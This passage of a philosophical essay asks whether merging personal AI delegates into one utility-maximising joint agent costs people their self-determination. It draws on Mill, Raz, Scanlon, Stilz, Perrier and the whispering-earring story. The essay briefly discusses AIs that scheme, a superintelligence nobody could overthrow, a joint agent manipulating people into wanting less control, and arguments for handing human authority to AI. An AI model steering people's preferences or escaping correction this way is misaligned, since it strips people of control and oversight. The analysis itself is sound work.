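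Offering people the chance to delegate a choice may affect how much they value making it themselves. Freundt and colleagues observe that their participants revealed a preference for choosing only when offered the chance to hand the choice over. The same people might have been just as content, or happier, if the chance had never come up and another person had picked a lottery for them. The adults who vote on a merger would know what they were giving up, but their grandchildren, if the joint agent had always planned their lives, might never think to ask for five plans.

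## Whether losing the decision is a real loss

If Ana's grandchildren never thought to ask for five plans, they might have lost nothing, or they might have lost something they had no way to notice. We can't settle this by measuring what people pay to keep a decision, because people also pay for things that lack the value they see in them, such as horoscopes. The case for refusing therefore needs a different kind of support for its second premise, that people who value deciding for its own sake are not mistaken.

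Ana thinks that deciding is worth wanting, and she could be wrong about that. If she only liked deciding, as some people like liquorice, she arguably couldn't be mistaken, and the joint agent could count taking it away as bad for her. But someone who merely likes liquorice has little reason to refuse a pill that ends the craving, and Ana would probably refuse a pill that made her content to have her life planned for her.

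### Why deciding might be good in itself

John Stuart Mill gave the best-known defence in *On Liberty* (1859). He thought that anyone with reasonable common sense does best to live in his own way, simply "because it is his own mode". Much of his argument is about results. People who choose for themselves strengthen their judgement, and a society in which people live differently finds out which ways of living work. But Mill also grants that a person might be guided along a good path without using any judgement, and asks what he would then be worth as a human being. He imagines machines in human form that build houses, try legal cases and say prayers, and thinks we would lose a great deal by exchanging people for them, even if the machines did everything well.

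Joseph Raz, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), describes an autonomous person as part author of her own life, and only part author because nobody chooses her parents or the century she is born in. According to Gustafsson's *A Paradox for the Intrinsic Value of Freedom of Choice* (2019), Raz holds that choosing has intrinsic value when the options offer different kinds of good, so that a rational person could choose any of them. Ana's plans are like this, since one offers the sea, another a career and another free time. If she has not yet settled how much each matters to her, there may be no best plan for a joint agent to discover. The agent would have to make the trade-off itself, and so decide what sort of life she has.

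This is probably the strongest argument for Ana, but on Raz's account it may not apply to her grandchildren. He thinks people need autonomy to live well in a society like ours, where careers and marriages depend on individual choice. In a society with other institutions, people might live well without it.

Thomas Hurka answers in *Why Value Autonomy?* (1987) that choosing from more options exercises agency more fully. If Ana picks the seaside job from five, she determines both that she works by the sea and that she doesn't run a hospital or live in the mountains. This explains why the options she turns down can matter, as food does to someone who is fasting. But a shopper who picks one of forty toothpastes also rules out thirty-nine others, and doing so hardly improves her life.

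Ian Carter's *A Measure of Freedom* (1999) argues that freedom has value apart from the value of any particular thing we are free to do. Similarly, we can want money before we know what we will spend it on. Part of Carter's case is that people are ignorant and fallible, so they cannot tell in advance which options will matter. In that part, freedom is valuable as a means to something else, and the argument would be weaker if a joint agent knew far more than we do.

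In *The Significance of Choice* (1988), T. M. Scanlon argues that a choice can matter because of what it expresses. He would like to pick the pictures for his own walls, even though an expert might pick better ones, because he wants the room to reflect his taste. He also wants a present for his wife to come from his own thoughts about her. He adds that being denied a choice other people have can be demeaning, because it marks a person as less competent. If everyone merged, nobody would be singled out in this way, but the pictures would still not express anyone's taste.

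### The case against

According to Pomona College's course notes *Philosophy, Politics, & Economics 160*, Gerald Dworkin's article *Is More Choice Better than Less?* (1982) attacks economists' usual assumption that an extra option cannot hurt because nobody has to take it. Dworkin points out that choosing takes time and effort, and that a new option makes people answerable for not using it. Once parents can test for a disability before birth, for example, others may blame them for having a disabled child.

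Dworkin also doubts that people want as much liberty as they can get. According to Pomona College's *Dworkin on choice*, he argues against the political philosopher John Rawls that most of us would prefer to restrict some liberties, such as the liberty to pollute. Dworkin finds intrinsic value in being recognised as someone capable of making choices, which does not require having more of them. A joint agent could perhaps recognise Ana in this sense while planning her life, but the recognition would be rather empty, like that of a parent who tells a teenager she is old enough to decide and then decides everything for her.

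Gustafsson goes further and adapts Jones and Sugden's theorem about significant options to argue that freedom of choice has no intrinsic value at all. If it had, he thinks, five conditions would hold:

1. If a rational person could prefer either of two options, a menu with both offers intrinsically better freedom of choice than a menu with only one of them.
2. Adding options does not improve a menu if every rational person must prefer something already on it to all of them.
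3. Adding options never makes the freedom of choice worse.
4. No menu with a single option offers better freedom of choice than another such menu.
5. The ranking is transitive.

His insurance example shows that they conflict. A rational person could prefer either buying insurance or going without it, but must prefer free insurance to both. The full menu {free, buy, skip} is no better than {free} by condition 2 and no worse by condition 3, so the two are equally good. The full menu is also at least as good as {buy, skip} by condition 3, and {buy, skip} is better than {buy} by condition 1. So {free} is better than {buy}, which condition 4 rules out.

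Anyone who wants to keep the intrinsic value of choice must give up one of the conditions, and Condition 3 is arguably the easiest. Someone who chooses between buying insurance and going without has to weigh money against risk, and her choice reveals something about her. If the insurance is free, she has nothing to weigh, which is Sugden's point about obviously superior options.

This reply fits Raz's view that choosing matters when reasons conflict. But it also implies that a good enough offer from the joint agent would reduce both how much Ana has to decide and the value of her choice.

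### A joint agent that never errs

A sceptic may say that making your own decisions is a sensible habit rather than something valuable in itself, because people who do so learn from their decisions, can correct their mistakes, and don't have to trust anyone else's motives. To test this, suppose that the joint agent always knows how each plan would turn out and how much Ana would like it. Suppose also that nobody can corrupt it, and that Ana knows all this.

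She then has no mistakes to correct and no reason for distrust. She might still learn something by choosing a town and discovering that she hates sea fog, but she would not need this knowledge for later choices, and the joint agent could tell her anyway. Carter's appeal to ignorance therefore fails too. Her remaining reasons to decide for herself are that she wants to be part author of her life, to exercise her own judgement and to express something by what she picks.

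The sceptic can object that people have always dealt with helpers who made mistakes or had aims of their own, so they may stay wary even when asked to assume that a representative has neither fault. Any remaining reluctance is therefore weak evidence that self-determination has intrinsic value. But even if we came to value something because it was useful, that doesn't show it has only instrumental value. Friendship may have begun as a way to survive winters, and most of us would still want friends if we didn't need them for that.

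The stipulation also doesn't specify what the joint agent is never wrong about. If deciding for herself is part of what makes Ana's life go well, an agent that was never wrong about what is good for her would sometimes tell her to decide for herself.

### The whispering earring

In 2012 the blogger Scott Alexander published a story about such an adviser, titled *Clarity didn't work, trying mysterianism*. A magical earring first whispers to its wearer, "Better for you if you take me off." If she ignores this warning, the earring never repeats it. From then on it advises her on her decisions, and its advice is always better than what she would have thought of herself. It doesn't steer her toward goals that aren't her own, and if a lazy afternoon would make her happiest, it recommends one.

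At first it speaks only about major decisions, then about breakfast, and finally about individual muscle movements, which she learns to carry out by reflex. The records cover 274 wearers, none of whom regretted following the advice. Most became rich and much loved, with large, happy families. But when priests prepared the bodies for burial, they found that the neocortex, the part of the brain most involved in thought, had wasted away.

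Many readers take the story as a warning against handing over one's agency. A commenter disagreed, asking why it matters who lives such a good life as long as someone does. Alexander asked in reply whether she would swallow a parasitic worm that ate her brain, took over her goals and then lived a similar but better life.

*Contra the usual interpretation of the whispering earring*, a 2026 post, makes the fullest case for the earring. It argues that if the wearer still loves her family and pursues her own goals after her neocortex has gone, the earring must be running whatever made her who she was, so she has moved to better hardware rather than died. The post calls the usual admiration for effort and self-direction "a moralization of friction". It argues that people with attention disorders take stimulants to help them start tasks, and nobody accuses them of betraying themselves. It adds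 that we already delegate most of what we do, since nobody consciously works out which muscles to contract to pronounce a word.

The comparison with stimulants would hold if the earring only helped a person act on decisions she had already made, but it makes the decisions for her. One commenter on the post wrote that if the chess champion Magnus Carlsen copied a computer's moves, he would win more games but play less chess. Another was tempted to wear the earring for practical tasks but not at all for a favourite video game. These replies suggest that the value of deciding depends on the activity. If Ana wants a good flat, she may as well let the earring find it, but if she wants to work out how to live, it cannot do that for her.

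The brain damage makes the story a weaker test because it gives readers a separate reason for horror. A commenter on the original story proposed a better version, a pair of glasses that make good choices look attractive. A huckster would look like a huckster, and salad would taste wonderful. The wearer could set the strength anywhere from 0 to 1 and would still feel that every choice was her own. It is much harder to say what she loses, which suggests that some of the earring's horror comes from the brain damage and the whispered orders.

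The earring's first advice is that the wearer would be better off taking it off. The post treats this as informed consent, a warning to people whose theory of identity implies that they will not survive. But the earring is always right, so she really would be better off without it. Following all of its later advice is therefore worse for her than following none, even though each piece improves on her own decision. This is possible if the decisions she gives up last are worth far more than the first, as with Ana's last few decisions in a merger.

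All of this also applies to a delegate that serves one person, as the earring serves only its wearer. If obeying the earring is a loss, Ana could suffer the same loss without a joint agent by doing whatever her own delegate recommended.

### Help with earning a million dollars

In *Free to Optimize* (2009), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, distinguishes two dangers of powerful help. One is that people may stop trying because they expect to be rescued, like some children with large trust funds. This would harm their character, though a clever helper might find ways to prevent it. The other danger is that what people get no longer depends on what they choose.

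Suppose an AI's goal is for you to have at least $1,000,000. It predicts that you will earn $999,750 by your own efforts, so it gives you $250 and leaves. By one way of counting, you earned 99.975 per cent of the money. But if the AI had predicted that you would do nothing, it would have given you the full million, so your work made no difference to the total.

If the AI instead gives everyone $1,000,000 regardless of what they earn, your earnings of $999,750 bring you to $1,999,750. The AI has helped you far more but interfered less, because your earnings leave you $999,750 richer than you would otherwise have been. Yudkowsky concludes that people may reasonably not want an outside agent to "optimize" them "too hard".

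He raises the obvious objection that this preference seems to depend on the AI's private reasoning. You might accept $250 from an AI that had only $250 to give, and resent the same sum from one that had calculated exactly what you needed. It seems odd to care how a helper reached a decision if the helper does the same thing either way.

A commenter gives a simpler explanation, that the preference depends on what the AI would have done if you had worked harder or less hard. This makes the preference much less odd, because we care about similar facts elsewhere. An employee, for example, may want to know whether her boss would have promoted her cousin regardless of the work. But Yudkowsky's imagined speaker would also object if the AI gave the flat million because it foresaw and wanted a total of exactly $1,999,750. The preference may therefore be impossible to satisfy when the AI can foresee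 everything.

In the example, helping without steering also costs $999,750 more than topping up the total. A joint agent with limited resources and billions of principals would have a strong reason to give each of them only what was missing. Yudkowsky himself suggests a world with better rules that are stable and simple enough for people to use for their own purposes. People don't pray to gravity to spare their aeroplanes, he writes, because gravity does not adapt itself to individuals. An agent that maximises a weighted sum case by case would adapt to individuals much more than gravity does.

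The example shows how Ana could lose something while getting exactly what she wanted, but it does not show that the loss is bad. Someone who mainly wants the money may be delighted that her income no longer depends on her effort.

### A country with a good neighbour

In *Decolonization and Self-Determination* (2015), the political philosopher Anna Stilz imagines a whole country that loses control of its affairs but is otherwise well treated. In her example, France overthrows the Libyan dictator Qaddafi in 2011 and annexes Libya. It governs justly and gives Libyans the same rights as other French citizens, including the vote. Stilz thinks the annexation would still be wrong.

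Neither good government nor the right to vote can explain why, because the Libyans have both. A referendum beforehand would not help if the French majority decided the result. Stilz's explanation is that citizens are "makers" of their institutions as well as "takers" of the benefits. They sustain a state together by obeying the law, paying taxes and voting. If they value doing so, they have an interest in living under the state they created, and rule by a competent neighbour cannot satisfy that interest.

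Her example of a university department is closer to Ana's situation. Stilz often disagrees with her colleagues about whom to hire, but she would rather they decide together. She would feel disrespected if the dean overruled the department, even if he appointed the candidate she had wanted.

The opposing view is that annexation seems wrong because of what annexations have usually been like. In the Congo, for example, King Leopold of Belgium's officials took families hostage to make the men collect rubber. Someone who could set such abuses aside might see nothing wrong with the French takeover. Stilz quotes Albert Einstein, who compared allegiance to a government with one's relationship with a life insurance company. He would not mind a change of firm if the new one offered equally good cover. Stilz concedes that if most people thought like Einstein, the objection to just rule by outsiders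 would be much weaker, though she expects most citizens would protest.

The example also supports Ana's case less than it seems to. Stilz defends the claims of groups that live in one territory and have representative institutions. She denies that scattered individuals, such as anarchists, have a right to self-determination merely because they reject their state. If most principals supported a joint agent and Ana did not, her position would be much like an anarchist's.

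A joint agent might even count as shared self-government, since people could build it together, value it as a common project and prefer it to rule by another country's agent. Stilz's theory requires that citizens can form and express dissenting views and that most of them willingly support their institutions, though it does not require full democracy. Approval alone is not enough support, because on her account a state depends on its citizens' continuing cooperation. But a joint agent that held all the assets and could run everything unaided would not need its principals to do anything. After creating it, they would mostly live under an institution they no longer helped to sustain.

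The annexation therefore supports collective self-determination directly, but individual self-determination only by analogy. Stilz explains why willing cooperation is good by comparing it to acting on one's own intentions instead of someone else's will. That comparison assumes that individual self-determination is valuable, so her discussion of Libya will not persuade anyone who doubts it.

### What could outweigh the loss

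These arguments make it plausible that Ana loses something when a joint agent decides for her. Whether she loses more than she gains is a further question, and the claim that no gain could ever outweigh the loss is much stronger. Stilz makes a similar distinction about groups that are alienated but justly treated. She thinks such a group has a real claim to redraw its borders, and that this claim can justify moderate burdens on other people but not every burden.

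*We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026), a guest essay published in June by the research organisation Forethought, is mainly about the second question. Its pseudonymous author argues that people should eventually pass most high-stakes decisions to AIs that reflect on moral questions and revise their values. The author expects such AIs to become more virtuous than people, far more intelligent and much faster, but says people should first have strong evidence that the AIs are not scheming and should test them on less important decisions.

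The essay argues that democratic participation is plausibly valuable only as a means to good outcomes. We elect representatives instead of deciding everything ourselves, we don't let children vote, and nobody thinks the public must approve each new cancer treatment. Even if participation has value of its own, the essay argues that the stakes outweigh it. If digital minds could one day vastly outnumber humans, giving up human control might benefit billions of them for every person who lost a say. The essay also considers it a mistake to keep a human veto, which it compares to letting a beginner veto Carlsen's chess moves.

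This is a serious argument about public decisions. A president who starts an avoidable war harms millions of people, and it would be strange to defend the war because humans had chosen it. But where Ana lives is mostly her own affair. A reader replying on Forethought's site draws this distinction, observing that most people already have little political power and can still have agency in their own lives. The essay suggests that people could keep control of the solar system while AIs directed more distant resources. That arrangement might let Ana keep all five of her plans.

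The comparison with chess is also weaker for private life. A chess player's aim is fixed, so a stronger player can pursue it better, but Ana may still be working out her aims when she chooses between a career and free time. Benefits to billions of digital minds could justify her loss without compensating her for it. The second question therefore has two versions, since a merger might be right overall and still leave her worse off.

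AI company leaders argued publicly about the same issue in November 2026. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for Axios that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Meta's Alexandr Wang had written that we should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. OpenAI's Sam Altman called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", as quoted by Castro (2026) in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*.

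Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejected Axios's suggestion that he wanted people to surrender their free will, though Axios stood by its report. Mills (2026), *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, quotes his statement that society should "never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination" to gain efficiency or security. He distinguished letting AI govern from letting it complete a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, and accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products.

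Amodei applies his "never" to government and accepts that automating particular tasks can save many lives, so it is not a general claim that no gain could outweigh the loss. According to Mills, he had said earlier that in many cases people will want to stay in charge even if they decide less well. This weaker claim is closer to Ana's. It implies that deciding is worth some loss in results, but not that it is worth any loss, however large.

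The absolute claim is very hard to believe about a single decision. If the joint agent could save a child's life by choosing Ana's job for her, she would be wrong to refuse. The claim is more plausible when applied to all of a person's decisions together. Mill thought that a person should not be free to sell himself into slavery, because he would be using his freedom to give it up. Someone who entered a permanent merger covering every decision would also be giving up their freedom, however kind the joint agent was.

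The value of deciding may therefore vary from case to case. *Do we have too much choice* describes a "Sufficiency View", on which once a person has enough choice, more of it adds nothing to her well-being or autonomy. It lists Dworkin and Raz among the philosophers who seem to assume something like this. If that view is right, Ana might lose nothing of value in a merger that only arranged the nurses' shifts, but one that planned her whole life could leave her with too little choice and much worse off overall.

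## Whether a joint agent could leave people their self-determination

A joint agent that planned Ana's whole life would take a great deal from her, but nobody has to build one that way. If people value making their own decisions, the designers can include that value in the utility functions the agent adds up. The agent would then have a reason to leave people choices, and the fifth premise of the case for refusing, that nothing the agent delivers replaces deciding for oneself, would seem to be false. This reply works well for the number of options Ana has, but less well for her control over them.

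### Counting choice as part of the outcome

The reply redescribes outcomes as what Sen calls comprehensive outcomes, which include how they came about. *Consequentialism in dynamic games* (Perea, 2025) gives the example of a quarrel. You are walking out on your friend Barbara, and you will slam the door if you think she would have shouted at you had you stayed, and close it quietly otherwise. You care about something besides outcomes if outcomes include only what people actually do, but not if they also include what Barbara would have done. Similarly, Ana's outcome can be described as "the seaside job, picked from five plans" instead of just "the seaside job".

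Harsanyi's theorem doesn't restrict what an outcome may contain, so it applies to these longer descriptions too. For simplicity, suppose that people care only about their own results and menus. The joint agent must then maximise

*u*₀ = *θ*₁*u*₁(*x*₁, *A*₁) + *θ*₂*u*₂(*x*₂, *A*₂) + … + *θ*ₙ*u*ₙ(*x*ₙ, *A*ₙ)

where *A*ᵢ is the menu from which person *i* picks *x*ᵢ. If everyone would rather pick a job than receive the same job as an order, the joint agent must agree with them.

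*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) raises practical, political and foundational objections to using AI to aggregate preferences. Longer descriptions also make the theorem's assumptions harder to meet, because Ana would have to rank lotteries whose prizes include impossible pairs of a job and a menu.

Perea also shows that a person can care only about consequences and still have no utility function over them. To have one, the strengths of her preferences must also add up. If she prefers one consequence to a second by 3 and the second to a third by 4, she must prefer the first to the third by 7. Under some technical conditions, this follows when everybody sees all past moves, but Perea gives an example with three players and hidden moves in which it fails. The principals of a joint agent would rarely see one another's moves. Still, this is hardly a reason to ignore the value of choosing,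 because economists idealise preferences in much the same way when they leave choice out.

### Keeping Ana's five plans open

Suppose the joint agent knows how much Ana values choosing and keeps her five plans open. It has to hold posts for her until she decides, so it can't arrange the other nurses' shifts quite as well, and the seaside job now takes 37 hours a week instead of 36. The longer hours make the job worth 78 to her instead of 80. As before, *a* is the value to her of each option beyond the first, and *d* is the value to her of making the choice herself.

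| | Worth to Ana |
|---|---|
| Her own delegate, five plans | 70 + 4*a* + *d* |
| Joint agent, one plan | 80 |
| Joint agent, five plans | 78 + 4*a* + *d* |

The joint agent's five plans are better than those of Ana's delegate by 8, whatever *a* and *d* are. If Ana refused the single plan only because she values having options and picking one, she should accept this offer.

The joint agent will not always keep Ana's plans open, though. She gains 4*a* + *d* − 2 from having five plans instead of one. If other people lose 6 in total when the plans are kept open, and everyone has the same weight, the joint agent keeps them open only if 4*a* + *d* is more than 8. It treats her wish to choose like any other wish, so a large enough loss to others outweighs it.

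The table leaves out whether Ana has a right to decide which job to seek. She has that right with her own delegate. Under the joint agent, she decides only with its permission, which it gives because leaving the decision to her currently produces the highest sum. Let *h* be the value to her of having the right. Her own delegate then gives her 70 + 4*a* + *d* + *h*, and she should refuse the joint agent's five plans only if *h* is more than 8.

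*h* also weakens the argument that nobody need be worse off, which assumed the joint agent could do whatever the separate delegates would have done. It could copy every action of Ana's delegate, and she would get the same job from the same five plans, but she would have that choice only because the joint agent allowed it. If *h* is large enough, no set of weights leaves her as well off as before.

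The joint agent could include *h* in its sum, but it couldn't provide *h* just by being generous. It can give Ana *h* only by giving up its power over the matter. Similarly, a landlord who lets a tenant stay as long as she likes is still her landlord, and she becomes the owner only if he signs over the deeds.

### A right or a reliable favour

A critic could reply that *h* is just distrust. If the joint agent is certain to leave Ana her choice, it may not seem to matter whether she has a right to it.

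Carter and Shnayderman (2018) support this view in *The Impossibility of "Freedom as Independence"*. They think possible interference reduces a person's freedom only in proportion to how likely it would be if she tried to act. Suppose that 4*a* + *d* is 12. Ana's five plans under the joint agent are then worth 90 to her, and she would lose 10 if the agent replaced them with the single plan worth 80. With a 5 per cent chance of this, her expected loss is 0.5. This risk alone would justify refusing only if the chance were over 80 per cent.

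*Freedom as independence* (List and Valentini, 2016) defends a stricter view, on which freedom requires a robust absence of constraints, so it is not enough that nobody happens to interfere. Carter and Shnayderman object that if the mere possibility of interference makes a person unfree, nobody is ever free to do anything. A husband taking a nap would be unfree because his wife could stab him with a kitchen knife, and anyone crossing a road in front of a driver would be unfree because the driver could run them over.

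This is a good objection to counting every possibility, but Ana doesn't need to do that. The wife would be committing a crime, whereas a joint agent that withdrew the village job because another family needed the house would be doing what its principals built it to do, so Ana would have no grounds for complaint. She wants to hold the choice by right so that she would have such grounds, which is different from wanting the withdrawal to be unlikely.

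Carter and Shnayderman concede that republicans such as Pettit can answer the knife example, because they count only power that someone can use with impunity. But they argue that some group might always take over the state and gain such power over everyone. Pettit answers by distinguishing power that an agent has now from power that it might acquire. We should worry about power that might arise in proportion to its probability, but existing power gives us a second reason for concern, however unlikely the agent is to use it. This second reason would apply to a joint agent, because it would exist and would know what it could do.

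I think *h* is therefore coherent. Perea's example of the quarrel also shows that *h* can be part of an ordinary preference, since it concerns what the joint agent would have done if Ana's choice had become inconvenient. But the preference can still be weak, because someone may see the difference between a right and a reliable favour and not give up 8 units to have the right instead.

### Choices that the joint agent can take back

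A written promise to leave Ana her choices may not give her *h* if the joint agent can break it. Sparrow (2023) argues in *Friendly AI will still be our master* that a friendly superintelligence would dominate people even if it never interfered with them. Governments must listen to reasons, and citizens can overthrow them if they don't. Nobody could overthrow a superintelligence, so it would behave well only as long as it wished to. Sparrow thinks that people would be free only if it could not act against their interests, and doubts that anyone could build such limits into it. Fixing its motives would also be risky, because its idea of our interests might come to differ from ours.

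Sparrow also doubts that something with such fixed limits on its desires would still count as an agent. Luck (2024) replies in *Freedom, AI and God* that most of us are incapable of wanting to torture a child for fun, yet we are still agents. Ana also needs a much narrower limit than Sparrow has in mind. The builders would only have to list the decisions that the joint agent may not make, without defining what is good for her.

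Luck's main objection is that Sparrow's argument proves too much. A perfectly good God would also have the power to interfere with us, and we could not remove him, so by the same reasoning we should hope that God does not exist. Luck instead suggests that we should want as much freedom as is compatible with being stopped for the right reasons. He imagines a future humanity, corrupted by luxury, that decides to destroy every alien civilisation that might threaten it, and argues that a friendly AI able to intervene would then be better than one that could not.

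This is a reason to let a joint agent prevent atrocities, but not to let it interfere with Ana's choice of town. Luck draws a similar line. He thinks it is clearly right to stop a parent from burning a child with a cigarette, but that it isn't worth interfering when a parent's scolding is slightly too harsh.

Even a well-drafted limit needs someone who can enforce it. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) points out that independent central banks answer to legislators partly because legislators can change a bank's mandate and occasionally do. People might keep a formal power to override a superintelligent agent and still be unable to use it. Ana's rights would be more secure if something outside the joint agent, such as a court with its own AI or a delegate that never merged, could detect a breach and act on it.

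### Menus that depend on other people

A joint agent can't give everyone a right to everything on their menu. Ana and Carl may both have the seaside job on their menus, but only one of them can take it. Tadenuma and Xu (2012), in *Extensions of the Fundamental Welfare Theorems in a Non-Welfaristic Framework*, analyse this problem for a market. They count a set of menus as feasible if each person could get any option on her own menu, given suitable choices by everyone else.

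The first welfare theorem is that, under certain conditions, a competitive market leaves no way to make one person better off without making another worse off. The second is that a market can reach any such efficient result after a suitable redistribution. Both usually concern only what people end up with. Tadenuma and Xu extend them to people who rank goods, menus of options, and pairs of the two.

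The extension works if everyone satisfies Sen's condition that one menu is better than another only if it contains something better than everything on the other. Even then, the market is efficient only when compared with sets of menus from which everyone could take their favourite at once. Without that restriction, two people could each prefer a menu containing the same wonderful option, even though only one of them could have it. Dishonest designers could make a joint agent look generous in the same way, by putting the same house on a thousand people's menus.

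If *a* is positive, Ana doesn't satisfy Sen's condition, because she prefers her five plans to a menu with only the best of them. Tadenuma and Xu show that the first theorem can fail for people who value larger menus as such. In their example, two people share ten units of each of two goods. In the market, each person chooses five units of each good from a menu of all bundles of up to ten units in total. If each menu lost the bundles with more than nine units of the second good, and gained some that combine almost all of the first good with up to one unit of the second, both people would still choose five units of each. But both would prefer the new menu, because they value a menu by adding up the utility of everything on it.

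Separate delegates trading in a market might therefore leave everyone with worse options than necessary, and a joint agent could in principle design better ones. So a person who mainly wants good options may have a reason to accept a merged representative.

Some decisions can't be made by each person separately. If the town has to decide where to put a new road, Ana cannot have her own route. She would lose little by letting a joint agent decide, because her delegate could never have settled the matter alone. *h* applies only to decisions she had a right to make herself.

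Pettit offers a way to identify these. He defines the basic liberties as choices that matter for a good life in a given society and that everyone can make at the same time. Taking the seaside job fails this test, but applying for any job and declining any offer pass it. Other people may still dislike what Ana does with such a liberty, as in Sen's liberal paradox, so a joint agent that protects it must sometimes accept a lower sum.

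### Claiming to value control more than one does

If a joint agent gives more to people who value control, people have a reason to exaggerate how much they value it. In the earlier example, Ana and Ben get 70 and 60 with separate delegates, 80 and 65 under policy A, and 95 and 40 under policy C. Suppose Ana doesn't care at all about holding choices by right, but says during the negotiations that it is worth 12 to her. She then appears to need at least 82 from the merger.

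Ben could satisfy Ana by agreeing to a random draw with a 2 in 15 chance of selecting policy C and policy A otherwise. Ana's expected gain would rise from 10 to 12, and Ben's would fall from 5 to about 1.7. The joint agent has to be indifferent between the two policies to accept the draw, so Ana's weight would rise from 0.6 to 0.625. If Ana claims an expected gain of more than 13, Ben does better alone and the merger fails, although both would have gained from policy A.

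People can also exaggerate their benefits after merging. Suppose keeping Ana's five plans open benefits her by 3 and imposes a loss of 6 on others. If the joint agent relies on what she tells it, she can claim a benefit of 10 and keep them open. Economists' usual remedy is to charge her for the loss her choice imposes on others. She would then have to pay 6 for a benefit of 3, and would decline.

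The charge gives people a reason to be honest, but it requires a common unit such as money, which lets rich people buy control more easily than poor people. Ana may also object to paying for a decision that she thinks is already hers. If she starts with the right to decide, others have to buy it from her. They would offer up to 6 and she would accept anything over 3, so the decision is the same, but she gets paid. She can still exaggerate as a seller, by claiming that she won't accept less than 5.9.

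A joint agent that could read people's values directly would not need their reports and would be harder to deceive. But many people who care about self-determination would dislike having their values read at least as much as they would dislike the charge.

### What one refusal costs other people

Ana may leave others worse off by refusing to merge, even if she has no wish to exploit anyone. Suppose that 101 nurses could merge, and that each nurse who joins gains 0.1 for every other nurse who does, because larger groups can arrange shifts better. If all of them join, each gains 10. If Ana stays out, she loses 10 and the other hundred lose 0.1 each, or 10 in total. Refusing is worthwhile from her own point of view if self-determination is worth more than 10 to her, but it has to be worth more than 20 if everyone's losses count equally.

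This is a real drawback, but she takes nothing from the other nurses that they had before. They are worse off only compared with a merger that needed her consent. Similarly, most of us think a talented singer may decline to join a choir, even if the concerts would be better with her.

This defence is weaker if other people depend on something that only Ana controls. If she is the only nurse within reach of an isolated village, her refusal to coordinate her shifts could leave patients without care. Those patients may have a claim to some of her time, but that claim would justify a rule about emergency cover much more easily than a merger covering her whole life.

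### Pricing, assigning and protecting rights

Perrier (2026), in *Post-AGI Economies*, builds self-determination into a formal model of a market with AI agents. A person's welfare in this model is

*W*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ, *r*ᵢ, *s*)

where *x*ᵢ is her ordinary goods, *r*ᵢ is her rights to autonomy, and *s* is the state of public institutions, including the rules on delegation and manipulation. Perrier deals with rights in three ways. People can buy and sell priced rights, they receive assigned rights as a fixed allocation, and institutions guarantee protected ones. Ana might sell her say over which shifts she works, receive a fixed number of vetoes, and have a guaranteed right to decline any job.

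Perrier proves a version of the first welfare theorem for this economy. If the market reaches a suitable equilibrium, no feasible change to goods and priced rights could make somebody better off without making anyone worse off. The proof follows the usual one:

1. Suppose there were such a change. Anyone who became better off could not have afforded her new bundle at the equilibrium prices, since otherwise she would have bought it.
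2. Everyone else's new bundle must cost at least as much as the old one. If it cost less, they could have bought something slightly better than it and been better off in the first place.
3. The new arrangement would therefore cost more in total. But at these prices the economy already produces the most valuable total it can, so the change was not feasible.

The theorem has demanding assumptions:

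- The rules settle in advance whose welfare counts, including whether any AI's does.
- Every right that affects welfare is priced, assigned or protected.
- Delegates serve their principals faithfully, or the cost of their unfaithfulness is priced in so that it no longer distorts what they choose.
- Nobody can manipulate another person's autonomy, beliefs or preferences without paying compensation or facing regulation.
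- Buyers can verify the quality and origin of what they buy, and know who is liable for it.
- Nobody is large enough to influence prices.
- Welfare changes smoothly, without sudden jumps, and people always want a little more of something that has a price.

The result is encouraging for people who want to keep separate delegates, because it shows that a market can be efficient even when its members value autonomy. But it doesn't settle whether Ana should merge, since it only covers arrangements with the same institutions and the same assigned and protected rights, and a merger would change all of these. Perrier notes that an arrangement that is efficient under one set of institutions may be worse than what another set allows. A joint agent that held everyone's assets would also violate the assumption about prices, since it would have nobody of comparable size to trade with.

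Perrier also gives a limit on the harm that an unfaithful delegate can do. If the delegate chooses for its principal and misjudges the worth of each option by at most some amount, she loses at most twice that amount compared with the best option available to the delegate. For example, if Ana's delegate is never wrong by more than 3 units, Ana loses at most 6. She could lose the full 6 if the delegate undervalued the best plan by 3 and overvalued the plan it chose by 3.

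Perrier considers the reply that people's preferences already include autonomy. He accepts it when those preferences are stable, informed and free from manipulation, but adds that people also need autonomy to form preferences. Putting self-determination into the sum therefore carries a danger. Satisfying Ana's wish for control takes resources, and persuading her to stop wanting it might take fewer. If *a*, *d* and *h* all fell to zero, the joint agent could give her one plan and report that she had lost nothing. Perrier calls an effect like this an "autonomy externality" if no price or rule accounts for it. Any terms of merger should therefore forbid the joint agent from influencing how much people want to decide for themselves.

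### Terms that Ana could accept

A protected sphere is a list of matters on which Ana's decision is final, which could include where she lives, which job offers she accepts and whom she marries. Within it she has *h*, because the joint agent may not act there even when doing so would raise the weighted sum. A joint agent bound in this way no longer maximises a weighted sum in every case, which is a drawback by the standard of Harsanyi's theorem. But Dai (2008), in *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers*, observed that two "rational" AIs may be unwilling to merge into another rational agent and yet agree to merge into an "irrational" one. People who value their rights could similarly refuse a joint agent that always maximises the sum but accept one that leaves them a protected sphere.

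The list has to be simple and stable enough for people to plan around. *Free to Optimize* compares this to the legal principle that courts should follow precedent, even when a fresh decision would be better, so that people can predict the law and arrange their own affairs. The essay adds that modern legal systems mostly fail by this standard, because nobody can know all the rules. In a comment on the essay, the author suggests that one person should be able to read the whole law in a month while sleeping eight hours a night.

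With a veto period, the joint agent would announce each decision in advance and give people time to object. This works only if Ana can veto only decisions about herself. If a million people could each block a common decision, and each had a 1 in 100,000 chance of objecting, the chance that nobody objected would be about 1 in 22,000. Ana also has to understand what she is vetoing. She might keep a small delegate of her own to read the announcements and warn her about the important ones.

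A right to leave would let her take her share of the assets and start again with her own delegate. It would give the joint agent a reason to treat her well, and she wouldn't need the power to switch it off for everyone else. However, it would rule out some bargains. In the draw between policies A and C, Ben has a 2 in 15 chance of getting 40, when he could have 60 by himself. Ana knows beforehand that he would leave if the draw went against him. Dividing the assets would also be difficult because, although a house has a price, the value of a well-arranged set of shifts depends on everyone staying.

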